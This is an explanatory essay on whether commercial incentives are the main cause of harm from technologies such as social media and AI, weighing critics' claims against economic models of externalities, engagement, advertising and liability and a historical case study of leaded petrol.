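# Misaligned commercial incentives as a cause of technological harm: the claim, the evidence from earlier technologies, and its bearing on AI risk

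## What the claim says and what would test it

A misaligned incentive is a reward for doing something that leaves users or the public worse off. Many critics of technology argue that such incentives, created by the way companies make money, are the main reason technologies do harm. They have said this most often about social media and, since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use, about artificial intelligence (AI). Critics made the same charge much earlier about tobacco, leaded petrol and the popular press.

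Much policy depends on whether the critics are right. If a company's way of earning money causes the harm, a legislature can reduce the harm by taxing the harmful activity, making the company liable or forbidding the business model. The same laws will cost money without reducing the harm if it has another cause.

### The claim in its holders' words

The best-known of these critics is Tristan Harris, a former "design ethicist" at Google who in 2018 co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for changes in social media and AI. In April 2021 he testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing where executives of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube also appeared. *Opening Testimonies* (Hendrix, 2021) collects the written statements of both sides. Fox Business' *Ex-Google employee* opens with Harris saying that the business model of the big platforms "is to create a society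 that is addicted, outraged, [and] polarized". *Big tech's addictive business model makes us 'attention vampires'* (The Sociable, 2021) puts the claim more carefully, saying that under a business model that preys on attention, people are "worth more" when they are addicted, outraged and polarized.

The careful claim, that outraged people are worth more to a company, is the one worth testing. It means only that outrage is profitable, which could be true even if nobody at the company wanted outrage or had noticed it. The claim that a company's business model is "to create" an outraged society, by contrast, implies a wicked purpose.

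Harris's organisation makes the point more generally. Center for Humane Technology's *The CHT Perspective* starts from a line attributed to Charlie Munger, the late business partner of the investor Warren Buffett: "Show me the incentive, and I'll show you the outcome." Its staff say that by studying incentives they can diagnose what technology is doing now and "even predict" what it will do later. They go further than Munger in saying that "by changing the incentives in tech, we can change the outcomes". GuruFocus' *Speech at Harvard University* (1995) records a more everyday example that Munger liked and told at Harvard in about June 1995. Federal Express had to move all its packages through one central site each night, and the night shift would not finish in time. Managers tried moral appeals and much else. Then someone noticed that the workers were paid by the hour, so they lost no pay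 by working slowly. The company began paying them by the shift, and the problem went away.

In *AI and the Evolution of Social Media*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) allow for causes besides commercial incentives. They list five attributes through which social media has harmed society: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in (the difficulty of leaving a service) and monopolization. They describe all five as double-edged and write, "The danger comes from who wields the sword". Even advertising, they write, became the internet's business model "more by accident than anything else", because there was no easy way to charge a tiny sum for a web page and users would not accept subscriptions. Still, most of the attributes they list are connected to making money. Platforms watch their users to sell better-targeted advertisements, and they promote what people will click on and share because it keeps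 them on the platform. Schneier and Sanders expect AI companies to face pressure to put advertisements into chatbot conversations, where users could hardly tell an honest recommendation from a paid one.

O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024), in *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is*, argue that technological risks are "frequently an outgrowth of misaligned economic incentives". They go further about existing platforms, saying that the problems of social media, search and recommendation were "never an engineering issue" but a matter of financial incentives. Their evidence comes from Amazon's product search. The sponsored products that shoppers clicked on most were on average 17% more expensive than the alternatives, and 33% lower in the ranking that Amazon's own software produced from quality, price and popularity. Amazon replied that the research overstates limited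 data and that the company labels its advertisements clearly. The figures are consistent with advertising having made search results worse, but they do not show what shoppers would have bought without it.

### Three strengths of the claim

These writers agree more in tone than in content. The weakest form of the claim is that commercial incentives contribute to some harms. Hardly anyone denies this, and one good case is enough to establish it. Most of what Schneier and Sanders recommend requires little more than this.

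The claim that incentives cause most of the harms is much stronger, and even ten good cases would not establish it. Testing it requires a roughly representative sample of harms, including some done by people who earned nothing from them. O'Reilly and colleagues make a claim this strong about platforms, but not about technology in general.

In its strongest form, the claim is that an observer can predict harms from incentives, and that changing the incentives would remove most of those harms. The Center for Humane Technology comes close to asserting both, and Harris (2024), in *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, wrote of generative AI that "we can predict the outcome now".

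Predicting the harm an incentive will cause is neither necessary nor sufficient for curing it. Federal Express found the cure only after everything else had failed, and the incentive looked obvious only in hindsight. Sergey Brin and Larry Page saw the problem in advance. Their 1998 paper introducing the Google search engine warned, as Schneier (2023) recalls in *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI*, that advertising income gives a search engine a reason to return poor results. Battelle (2007) reproduces their example. The top result for "cellular phone" in their prototype was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, and an engine that took money for phone advertisements would have had trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They therefore expected such engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". This was a real prediction, because they made it beforehand, derived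 it from an incentive and identified who would lose, but it did not stop Google from later selling advertising.

Harris's forecast for AI is looser. For social media, which he calls society's first large-scale contact with AI, he names the incentive as the pursuit of user activity for advertising revenue. For generative AI, he names "the pressure to be first to market". He may be right both times. But an analyst who chooses the incentive after seeing the product can find one to fit almost any outcome, so this kind of forecast is a strong test of the claim only if the forecaster names the incentive and the harm beforehand.

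### How a way of earning money is supposed to do harm

The argument relies on three terms. An *externality* is a harm or benefit to people who are not party to a transaction, such as the sleep neighbours lose when someone hires a loud band for a party. An *internality* is a harm people do to their later selves through limited self-control or foresight, such as the tiredness that follows staying up for one more episode. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of the thing they want. A school pursues a proxy when it drills its pupils for the exam because pass rates are easier to measure than learning.

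*Engagement* means measured user activity on a service, such as clicks, comments, shares, viewing time and return visits. Someone who opens an app to check the time of a party, but stays for forty minutes and quarrels with a stranger, has generated a lot of engagement. Under an *advertising-funded model*, a business gives its service away and sells its users' attention to advertisers, as the publisher of a free newspaper does.

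Advertisers pay for attention, so the company tunes its service for engagement, which is a poor proxy for what users value. In *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Harris gives the example of drivers on a freeway who all turn to stare at a car crash. He says they are not expressing a wish for more car crashes, but a platform that measures attention will treat their stares as one. The service then drifts towards whatever holds attention, and the harm falls on users later or on everybody else.

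Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and studied economics, showed why the last distinction matters when he sorted the alleged harms for Harris. Compulsive use is an internality. False political belief is mostly an externality, because one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who enjoys a false belief suffers very little from it and the harm falls on the rest of the country. Harris favours subscriptions because a company funded by a yearly fee gains by being worth the fee, even to someone who uses its product for five minutes a day. Subscriptions might well reduce compulsive use, but it is less clear why they would reduce false belief, because people who enjoy flattering falsehoods may be quite willing to pay for them.

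Wiblin also doubted that the advertising model is as misaligned as it looks. A user who decides at New Year that Facebook has not improved her life may leave, and the company then loses her attention for good. Harris granted that Facebook had made this argument itself. The argument works up to a point for internalities, but not for externalities, because the people who bear them may not be customers.

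### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test is whether the harm would have occurred if the actor had been paid or governed differently. It helps separate three questions that critics tend to answer together: whether there was harm, whether the profit motive caused it, and whether different incentives would have prevented it. If Munger's account is accurate, the Federal Express story is about as clear a test as one can get, because the result changed when the pay did, while the packages and the deadline stayed the same.

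Few cases are this clear. Harris describes how Facebook replaced its engagement target with one for "meaningful social interactions", which as he understood it favoured posts that friends of friends were likely to respond to. Several European political parties then found that their policy documents did worse and their polarizing posts did better. Advertisers still paid for Facebook, so the company had changed its proxy but not its incentive. The episode therefore tests only the proxy, and doesn't show that changing the incentive would fail to help.

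The question about prevention also depends on whether the alternative is feasible. Wiblin roughly estimates that Facebook earns some tens of cents for each hour an American user spends on it, which makes a subscription sound cheap. But the people most willing to pay are the rich, whose attention advertisers value most, and Facebook would be unlikely to redesign the whole service for a subscribing minority.

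The cause that first produces a harm (*onset*) may also differ from the cause that keeps it going once it is known (*persistence*). O'Reilly and colleagues say that platforms first deployed their algorithms to benefit users and turned them towards profit later, as growth slowed. Schneier and Sanders say that the advertising model began as a makeshift and that lock-in now protects it, because nobody can easily leave a network while all their friends are still there. A harm could therefore begin by accident and persist because it is profitable. Judging onset requires knowing what people could have foreseen at the start, while the useful evidence on persistence is what the company did after it found out about the harm.

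### Rival explanations

Perhaps *users want the harmful thing*. They choose these products freely, and tabloids sold sensational stories long before news feeds existed. If this is right, the harm should continue even if someone else paid for the products. Harris answers that the platforms act like a fun-house mirror, enlarging whichever tastes are profitable.

Another possible explanation is that nobody foresaw the harm. O'Reilly and colleagues credit David Collingridge with the thesis that trying to predict the risks of a new technology is futile, and they add that Einstein saw no sign of obtainable nuclear energy ten years before Enrico Fermi completed a reactor. They accept the thesis for technical surprises but not for the pursuit of profit, which they call predictable. Ignorance is also a better explanation of why a harm starts than of why it continues.

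Another possible explanation is that *complex systems fail*, whatever anyone intends. According to Harris, Facebook promoted its groups to bring people closer together, and its software then recommended anti-vaccine groups to mothers who had joined a group about home-made baby food. This case involved both good intentions and ranking by engagement, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

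*Governments or malicious users* may have caused the harm. Harris himself gives an example that counts against his claim. In 1983, a Soviet campaign used an anonymous letter in an Indian newspaper to plant the story that HIV was an American bioweapon, and the story spread widely without any social network.

Finally, *the capability may be dangerous whoever holds it*. The harms from generative AI that Harris listed in 2024 include scams with cloned voices, fake nude pictures of teenagers and blackmail with faked audio. Swindlers and bullies commit these harms, and a university that gave away the same tools would have equipped them just as well. A company's haste can increase the harm, but it is not the whole cause.

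These five rival explanations are compatible with one another. For example, a company can sell people what they want while a foreign state deceives them through the same system, which nobody fully understands. The rivals are also consistent with the claim that incentives contribute to some harms, but if they account for very much of the harm, the stronger claim that incentives cause most harms is false.

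### A sympathetic questioner

Wiblin said he came to the interview sympathetic to the conclusions of *The Social Dilemma*, the 2020 Netflix documentary that features Harris, but not fully convinced by its arguments. Several of his questions are counterfactual tests. He suggested that critics compare social media with an ideal world of thoughtful readers when they should compare it with what "would be there otherwise", namely tabloids, television and like-minded friends. He called WhatsApp "kind of like a control group" because it has no ranked feed and perhaps no targeted advertising, yet conspiracy theories spread there too, with deadly results. Australians use the same platforms as Americans but, in his impression, had not become nearly as polarized.

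On Australia, Harris replied that platforms amplify existing division, so an already divided country suffers more. This is plausible, but it means that the platform is not a sufficient cause. On WhatsApp, he pointed to first-time internet users who trust what others share, and to Facebook's race to capture new markets. That race is driven by a commercial incentive, but a different one from the incentive involving engagement and advertising.

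Harris's more general defence was to "zoom out and blur your eyes". He argued that the companies change their algorithms so often that any measurement describes a system no longer in use. That is a fair point, but a trend viewed so loosely is compatible with every rival explanation on the list. When Harris said that YouTube had recommended videos from the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's outlet 15 billion times, Wiblin asked how many recommendations YouTube makes altogether. Harris had no total, but answered that a tiny share of an enormous number is still large and that outsiders cannot get the data. He compared this to Exxon owning every station that measures carbon dioxide. The lack of data is a good reason to want the companies' records, but it does not justify assuming that the harm is large, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

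Harris conceded that the platforms had greatly reduced these problems over the previous two years, under pressure from critics. He said YouTube had reported cutting its recommendations of conspiracy theories and borderline content by roughly 70% to 80%. YouTube was still funded by advertising at the time. Less than five months later, according to The Sociable, he told the Senate that no amount of content moderation could fix the core problem. He could reply that bad publicity is also an incentive, and that the companies would slip back without it. That may be true, but "incentive" then means much more than the business model, and the claim becomes harder to refute.

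### What each kind of evidence can show

The outcomes of old industries are known and their archives are often open, so histories of them can show who knew what, and when. These histories are good evidence about the persistence of harm, but poor evidence about how often the profit motive causes it, because historians write about the disasters. Harms by governments and other actors without a profit motive provide part of the missing comparison. They can show that a given harm can occur without the profit motive, but not that the motive played no part where it was present.

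Newspapers and broadcasters have been funded by subscriptions, advertising, licence fees and state grants. Comparing outlets with different funding is the closest thing to a counterfactual test across a whole society, but law, technology and audience tend to change along with the funding, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Company records are the best source on what companies knew and why they acted. But litigants choose which pages to bring forward, and an employee's belief that a product does harm is not a measurement of the harm.

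Randomized experiments give the clearest evidence of cause. Most change one person's feed for a few weeks while everyone else's stays the same, so they can miss harms that arise only when a whole society uses the service. They also test a feature rather than a business model, unless the experimenter changes who pays. The short record on AI can show what companies do under commercial pressure, but there is no outcome yet to compare with forecasts of the gravest harms critics fear.

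## Economic theory: when the pursuit of profit produces harm

Economists have shown that whether the pursuit of profit causes harm depends on a few conditions, such as whether the people who could be harmed have any say in the decision, and whether a court can make the company pay damages.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

A firm that seeks to maximize profit keeps producing until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. At that point, private marginal benefit equals private marginal cost, where "marginal" means "of one more unit". If each unit also harms outsiders, the firm produces too much because it does not count that harm.

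Suppose a factory sells its product for $10 a unit, and the first unit costs $1 to make, the second $2, and so on. It will make ten units. Now suppose its smoke does $3 of damage to the neighbours for every unit. The eighth unit then costs $11, $8 to the factory and $3 to the neighbours, but is worth only $10 to its buyer. The ninth and tenth are worse. The factory gains $3 from those three units, while the neighbours lose $9. The best output is therefore seven units, even though making them still produces some smoke.

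Arthur Pigou gave this argument about externalities its standard form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was factory smoke, and he counted the damage to buildings and vegetables, the extra washing and the extra artificial light. His remedy was a tax. If the factory's owner has to pay $3 for each unit, he will choose to stop at seven.

Pigou thought that profit-seekers also produce too little of some good things, because benefits can go to outsiders too. He considered scientific research the most important case. By the same reasoning, companies will probably do too little research into the dangers of their technology, because their rivals get the results for free.

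Some losses to outsiders do not count against a technology in this way. When a better process lowers prices, the owners of the old machines lose money, but buyers gain at least as much. Pigou therefore rejected the argument that railways should have had to compensate the canals. Likewise, a newspaper's loss of readers to a website does not by itself show that the website does harm.

Pigou's argument also applies beyond companies, to anyone who makes a decision without bearing its full cost. His examples include a landowner whose game-keeping lets rabbits overrun the farm next door, and motorists who wear out the roads. The argument therefore supports the critics' remedy of changing what an action costs better than it supports their view that companies are the main culprits.

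### Quality and the marginal customer

A firm can also serve its own customers badly without deceiving them. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, considered a monopoly that chooses both the quality and the price of its product. When it improves the product, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to its marginal customer, the one only just willing to buy. Its keener customers may value the improvement far more, but the price does not reflect this. The firm therefore compares the cost of quality with the marginal customer's valuation, when it should use the average valuation over all customers.

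Suppose a messaging app has 100 subscribers and no running costs. Eighty of them would pay up to $22 a year and twenty would pay up to $20, so the company earns the most by charging everyone $20, which brings in $2,000. A filter against fraud would cost $3 per subscriber. It is worth $5 to each of the eighty and $1 to each of the twenty, or $4.20 on average, so the company ought to install it. But to keep all its subscribers, the company could charge no more than $21, which would leave $1,800 after paying for the filter. If it charged $27, it would lose the twenty and have $1,920 left. Both amounts are less than the $2,000 it earns without the filter, so it doesn't install one.

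A firm can also supply too much of a feature, if the marginal customer cares about it more than the average customer does. A feed designed to keep people who are about to get bored may be more frantic than most of its users would like. Subscriptions do not remove this distortion, since the customers in the example already pay. A regulator would also have trouble correcting it because, as Spence points out, the regulator needs to know the average valuation and cannot infer it from prices.

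### When longer use means less benefit

Spence assumes that users know what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They also assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so greed cannot explain any harm in their model. The platform can still misjudge what users want, like a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

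In the model, a user looks at one item after another. She has a reflective self, whose preferences count as her real ones, and an impulsive self. While she is still interested, each item is worth *v* to her on average. Each item also takes time she could have spent on something else, which is worth *W* to her. After each item, she stays interested with probability *q*. But with probability *p*, the item tempts her impulsive self, which goes straight on to the next one whether or not she is still interested. Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

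Her visit then has two parts. She looks at 1/(1 − *q*) items on average before she has had enough, and *p*/(1 − *p*) more because she cannot stop. This gives two formulas:

Expected number of items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second formula gives a negative number, she stays away and both quantities are zero. With *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the results are as follows.

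| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected items viewed | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform measured only engagement, its results would seem to improve until *p* reached 0.8, while its user's benefit fell to zero. Beyond that point, she stops using the service. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that, when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

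But more engagement is not always bad. If the items become more valuable, or keep a user interested for longer without losing value, her visits get longer and she benefits more. The platform cannot tell from the length of her visits whether more engagement is good or bad for her. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best content only if it is more moreish, or if it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item, as a long series of instructional videos does when one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly the best thing a platform can do for its users. Researchers can investigate whether a real feed is like that by asking people how long they had wanted to stay.

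This model is a problem for the claim that commercial incentives are the main cause of harm. In the model, a bad proxy is enough to let users down, and a charity that relied on the same proxy would make the same mistake. The incentive matters more once the platform learns that the proxy is bad. If a survey showed that users regretted their long visits, a well-meaning platform would change the feed, but a company that earns more when users stay longer would have a reason not to.

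The model also implies less harm than critics usually allege. The user's reflective self knows her weakness and stays away when a visit isn't worth it, so on average she is never worse off than without the service. Net harm arises only if users misjudge what the service will do to them or if it harms outsiders. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments, so ranking software learns to provoke them, and the resulting clicks train the software further. Over millions of users, this may produce a wider harm, polarization, although no one intended it. The paper proposes a mechanism and a research programme but does not measure how much polarization arises this way.

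### Advertising against subscription

An example shows what the subscriptions Harris favours might and might not achieve. Suppose a company can show a user one of three feeds, which all cost the same to run. Advertisers pay one cent for each minute she spends on the feed.

| Feed | Minutes a day | Value to the user | Advertising income | Cost to outsiders | Value minus cost to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
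| A | 60 | $0.30 | $0.60 | $0 | $0.30 |
| B | 30 | $0.90 | $0.30 | $0 | $0.90 |
| C | 45 | $1.00 | $0.45 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

An advertising-funded company picks feed A because it profits from the user's time. A subscription company that can charge her the full value of the feed picks C, because she will pay $1.00 for it and only $0.90 for B. But B is best once the effects on outsiders are counted. C might, for example, contain slander that she enjoys but that harms people who never use the service. Subscriptions correct the distortion from selling attention, but not the one Pigou described, which comes from harm to outsiders. A tax of $0.50 on feed C would correct that too, because the company would then earn more from B.

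The example depends on the company being able to charge the full value of the feed. If it could, it would earn $1.00 from subscriptions instead of $0.60 from advertising, and would switch without a law requiring it. If it can collect only half the value, perhaps because it cannot tell which users would pay more, subscriptions bring in at most $0.50 and it will prefer advertising. Charging the full value also means that the user gains nothing from feed C, because she pays the full $1.00 it is worth to her, whereas the much worse feed A was free and left her $0.30 better off. A change of business model can therefore create more value without making users better off.

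A more elaborate model leads to a similar conclusion about subscriptions and a harsher one about advertising. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) consider a platform that offers entertainment, a manufacturer that sells one product, and users whom the product may or may not suit. Ads carry some real information, but they sometimes make the product look suitable for users when it isn't. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, while naive users underestimate it.

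In one of their numerical examples, the product suits half of all users. The advertisement gives a good impression to 70% of the users the product suits and 30% of the rest. A sophisticated user raises her estimate that the product suits her from 50% to 70% after a good impression and lowers it to 30% after a bad one, so the average estimate stays at 50%. A naive user thinks good impressions are never wrong, so her estimate rises to 100% after a good one and falls only to about 23% after a bad one, for an average of about 62%. Under the model's assumptions about demand, advertising therefore increases the manufacturer's sales to naive users but not to sophisticated ones, so the manufacturer will pay the platform only to reach naive users.

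If naive users misread advertisements badly enough, the platform chooses advertising over subscriptions. It then shows so many advertisements that naive users are only just willing to stay, and sophisticated users leave. Naive users buy too much, and their extra demand leads the manufacturer to raise its price, which sophisticated customers also pay. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform had never existed. With a subscription, they are only as well off as they would be without the platform, because the fee equals the extra value they get from its entertainment over their next-best pastime.

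In the model, offering an optional advertisement-free plan makes advertising more likely, because the platform can then exploit naive users without losing sophisticated ones. Competition is only a partial remedy. Two manufacturers with identical products would normally undercut each other until the price fell to cost, but advertisements give people different impressions of the two products, so both can charge more. Competition between two platforms does drive subscription fees down to zero. If advertisements are informative enough, though, the platforms earn their revenue from advertising instead, and naive users choose the plan with more advertising because they overrate what they learn from it. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a tax on advertising revenue can make users better off. They do not favour a ban, since the best outcome in their model includes some advertising.

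The model gives critics a mechanism by which a business model can harm even people who do not use the service. But the harm consists of unwise purchases and higher prices. The model leaves out outrage and compulsive use, since everyone who joins the platform spends the same fixed time there. It also assumes that everyone enjoys the entertainment equally, so a subscription fee shuts nobody out. In reality, a fee would exclude some people who now use these services for free, and that would count in favour of advertising.

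### Liability and firms that cannot pay

A tax makes a company pay as it goes along. The law of liability makes it pay after the harm is done, and a company that looks ahead will weigh the cost of a precaution against what it expects to pay:

Expected payment = probability that a court holds the company liable × damages it pays

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm, and that a safety system costing $2 million a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so the system is well worth its cost. If a court would certainly hold the company liable and the company has $5 billion, its expected payment is also $10 million a year, so it will buy the system to save money.

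Now suppose the company has only $100 million. An accident would bankrupt it, but it cannot lose more than it has, so its expected payment is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million. It therefore saves money by leaving the system out. The system pays for itself only if the company has more than $200 million, which is still less than the whole harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this situation, in which an injurer cannot pay all that it legally owes, and points out that it can arise for firms as well as individuals. A large company can also create the problem deliberately by putting its most dangerous work into a small subsidiary.

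Liability can also fail when victims cannot prove who hurt them. If the $5 billion company is held liable for only one accident in ten, its expected payment falls to $1 million, and it too will leave the system out. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this "disappearing defendant" problem from the judgment-proof problem because earlier writers had used the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters for policy. Tripling the damages would raise the rich company's expected payment to $3 million, enough to make it buy the system, but would have no effect on the company with $100 million, which couldn't pay the original sum.

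Firms that cannot pay for the harm they might do will also take up dangerous activities too often, as Shavell showed in a later model. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), he examined two remedies. The law can require a minimum level of assets, but this may keep out some small firms whose work is worth having. Requiring insurance helps if the insurer can see how careful the firm is, because a careless firm then pays a higher premium. If the insurer cannot see this, insurance makes matters worse, since the firm has even less to lose from an accident.

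### When safety is profitable

The same desire for profit can make a company careful. Consider a dairy that earns $100,000 a year and could save $150,000 by not testing its milk for one year. At an interest rate of 10%, its future profits are worth $1 million today. If untested milk makes its customers ill, and they find out why and never come back, the dairy gains $150,000 and loses $1 million. In general, skipping the tests is a bad bargain if

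Saving < probability of discovery × value of future business

For this dairy, testing pays as long as the probability of discovery is above 15%.

Several conditions must hold for this to work. Customers must buy repeatedly, or the dairy has no future business to lose. Its reputation must spread, so that people who did not fall ill also stop buying. The harm must be visible and easy to trace, which is much more likely if people fall ill the next morning than if they fall ill thirty years later. These conditions protect customers but do little for outsiders. If the dairy lets slurry run into a river, its customers may never hear of it, or may not care. The fishermen downstream need a law they can enforce and a dairy with enough money to compensate them. If they have both, the dairy will handle its slurry as carefully as its milk. It may also pay an independent inspector, because proof of safety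 attracts customers and lowers its insurance premium.

Each condition can fail. Pigou noticed that a tenant known for leaving property in good condition gets better terms on his next lease, but he thought the effect was small because leases come up so rarely. Farmers near the end of a lease often took so much out of the land that its yield was poor for years. Fierce competition can have the same effect as a short lease. If rivals push the dairy's profits down to $10,000 a year, its future business is worth only $100,000, and it gains by skipping the tests even if its customers are certain to find out. Competition is therefore not always good for safety, a concern that also motivates models of races between AI developers.

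### Predictions that evidence can check

If Pigou's account is right, companies will go on harming outsiders after they know about the harm, and will stop when a tax, a ban or enforceable liability makes the harm expensive for them. We should also expect them to deal sooner with harms that their own customers can see and trace, even where the law is weak. Evidence that companies often stop causing profitable but hidden harms without outside pressure would count against the account.

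Judging by the three feeds, switching from advertising to subscriptions should reduce compulsive use more reliably than it reduces harm to outsiders, which could even increase. If subscribers use a service just as compulsively as people use a free one, advertising probably didn't cause the compulsive use.

Kleinberg and his co-authors' model implies that a public or non-profit service that maximises engagement should disappoint its users in the same way as a commercial one. It also suggests testing whether engagement is a good proxy for user satisfaction by making a single service's feed less moreish. If people then spend less time on the service, engagement was a bad proxy if they are more satisfied and a reasonable one if they are less satisfied.

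Shavell's argument about liability implies that companies with few assets will take greater risks than rich companies that use the same technology. It also implies that the threat of a lawsuit will do least to prevent the largest accidents, which would cost more than any company owns.

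## Industrial case histories: leaded petrol, tobacco, CFCs and steam boilers

Historians can check Pigou's account against leaded petrol, cigarettes, CFC refrigerants and steam boilers, because the outcomes are known and many of the archives are open.

### Leaded petrol

In early car engines the fuel tended to ignite too soon, which made the engine knock and limited its power. General Motors wanted a more powerful Cadillac, so its head of research, Charles Kettering, and his chemist Thomas Midgley began looking for a cure in 1916. In December 1921 they found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped the knock, at a cost of about a penny a gallon (Kovarik, *ETHYL*, 2005).

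Alcohol also worked. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that two months earlier Midgley had driven from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol and praised its "tremendous advantages" to his fellow engineers. But he thought that alcohol from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company reported in 1925 that producers could make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents. A blend with 10% alcohol was enough to stop the knock. At Midgley's price, a gallon of that blend would have contained 20 cents' worth of alcohol, too expensive to compete with a penny's worth of lead. At Ford's price, it would have contained one or two cents' worth, and the alcohol would also have replaced some of the petrol. Midgley worked for GM and Ford was its rival, so both had an interest in the estimates they gave.

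GM's own interest is clearer. It could patent the use of lead in petrol but not alcohol, which anyone can distil. In 1923 Midgley calculated that lead could capture a fifth of the petrol market at a profit of 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, with the chemical company DuPont, a part-owner of GM, as their partner. They chose the name to avoid using the word "lead" with customers.

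The developers of leaded petrol knew that lead was a poison, as physicians had since antiquity. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked GM about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

In October 1924, workers making the lead additive at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate, and five died within days. Needleman and Gee's figures imply at least 11 deaths across the partners' three sites, and Kovarik's imply at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. The US Bureau of Mines then reported that its animal tests showed little danger to the public. GM had paid for the tests, and the bureau had agreed to submit its drafts to Ethyl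 for approval. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the leading American authority on lead poisoning, objected that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up.

The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925. By then Midgley and Kettering were claiming that there was no known substitute for lead, although they had discussed several in their own papers. The US Commerce Department had also just reported that two dozen other countries routinely used alternatives, mostly alcohol blends. Observers expected the conference to examine these alternatives over several days, but it ended in less than seven hours without doing so. Hamilton told the meeting that one might control conditions inside a factory, but not across a whole country. Frank Howard, who summed up for the industry, called the additive an "apparent gift of God".

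Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. To estimate how much lead people breathed in the street, a committee member relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but it warned that wider use over a longer time might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government did not, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and GM funded all the research on the additive.

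Robert Kehoe, who ran a laboratory in Cincinnati and was also Ethyl's medical director, did much of this research. He found lead in workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican farmers who lived far from any factory. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a threshold, which he set for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. But his first comparison group worked in the same plant as the exposed men and breathed much the same air, so the comparison could have hidden the harm.

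The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech who was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. He found that modern lead contaminated everything in his laboratory, including his hair. In 1965 he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the article for the journal and advised publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding, and Kovarik reports that oil men on a Caltech board pressed for his dismissal. Cores of Arctic ice later confirmed that lead levels had risen greatly since the industrial revolution.

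By then GM's interests had changed. It had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in exhaust emissions, and GM planned to make them with the catalytic converter, which needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins its platinum surface. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also limited lead on health grounds, partly because, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium, it feared that someone would invent a converter without platinum. Ethyl and DuPont challenged the rules in court, won in 1974 and lost in 1976.

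From 1982 to 1987 the EPA let refineries trade their lead allowances. Under a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon, for example, a refinery that made 100 million gallons with 0.6 grams in each could sell its unused 50 million grams to a refinery that had not yet changed its equipment. Each trade left the total unchanged, but it gave refineries that could change cheaply a financial reason to do so early. The lead was reduced by the limit itself, which the EPA lowered to 0.5 grams per gallon in 1985 and 0.1 in 1986.

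In the mid-1970s young American children had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By 1996 the average was 3.6. Reducing lead in petrol contributed to this fall, but so did reducing it in food cans and paint. The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987.

Profit explains very well why the harm persisted and explains much of why it began, but "the profit motive" is too broad a name for the cause. By the mid-1930s every major American brand except Sunoco sold petrol with Ethyl's additive. Sunoco's owner also wanted profits, but it had no stake in Ethyl and had its own ways of preventing knock. GM and its partners differed from other profit-seeking companies because they owned the additive.

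Leaded petrol might have dominated the market even without the industry's misconduct. In the 1930s an alcohol blend called Agrol sold at the same price as leaded petrol but cost dealers a penny more to handle, and its plant had closed by 1939. Ethyl had made competition harder by refusing to supply dealers who cut prices or sold alcohol blends, until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1940. The Federal Trade Commission had also ordered a competitor in 1936 to stop calling leaded petrol dangerous. Even without these obstacles, the extra penny would have given dealers a reason to prefer leaded petrol, and neither they nor drivers had to pay for the damage to children.

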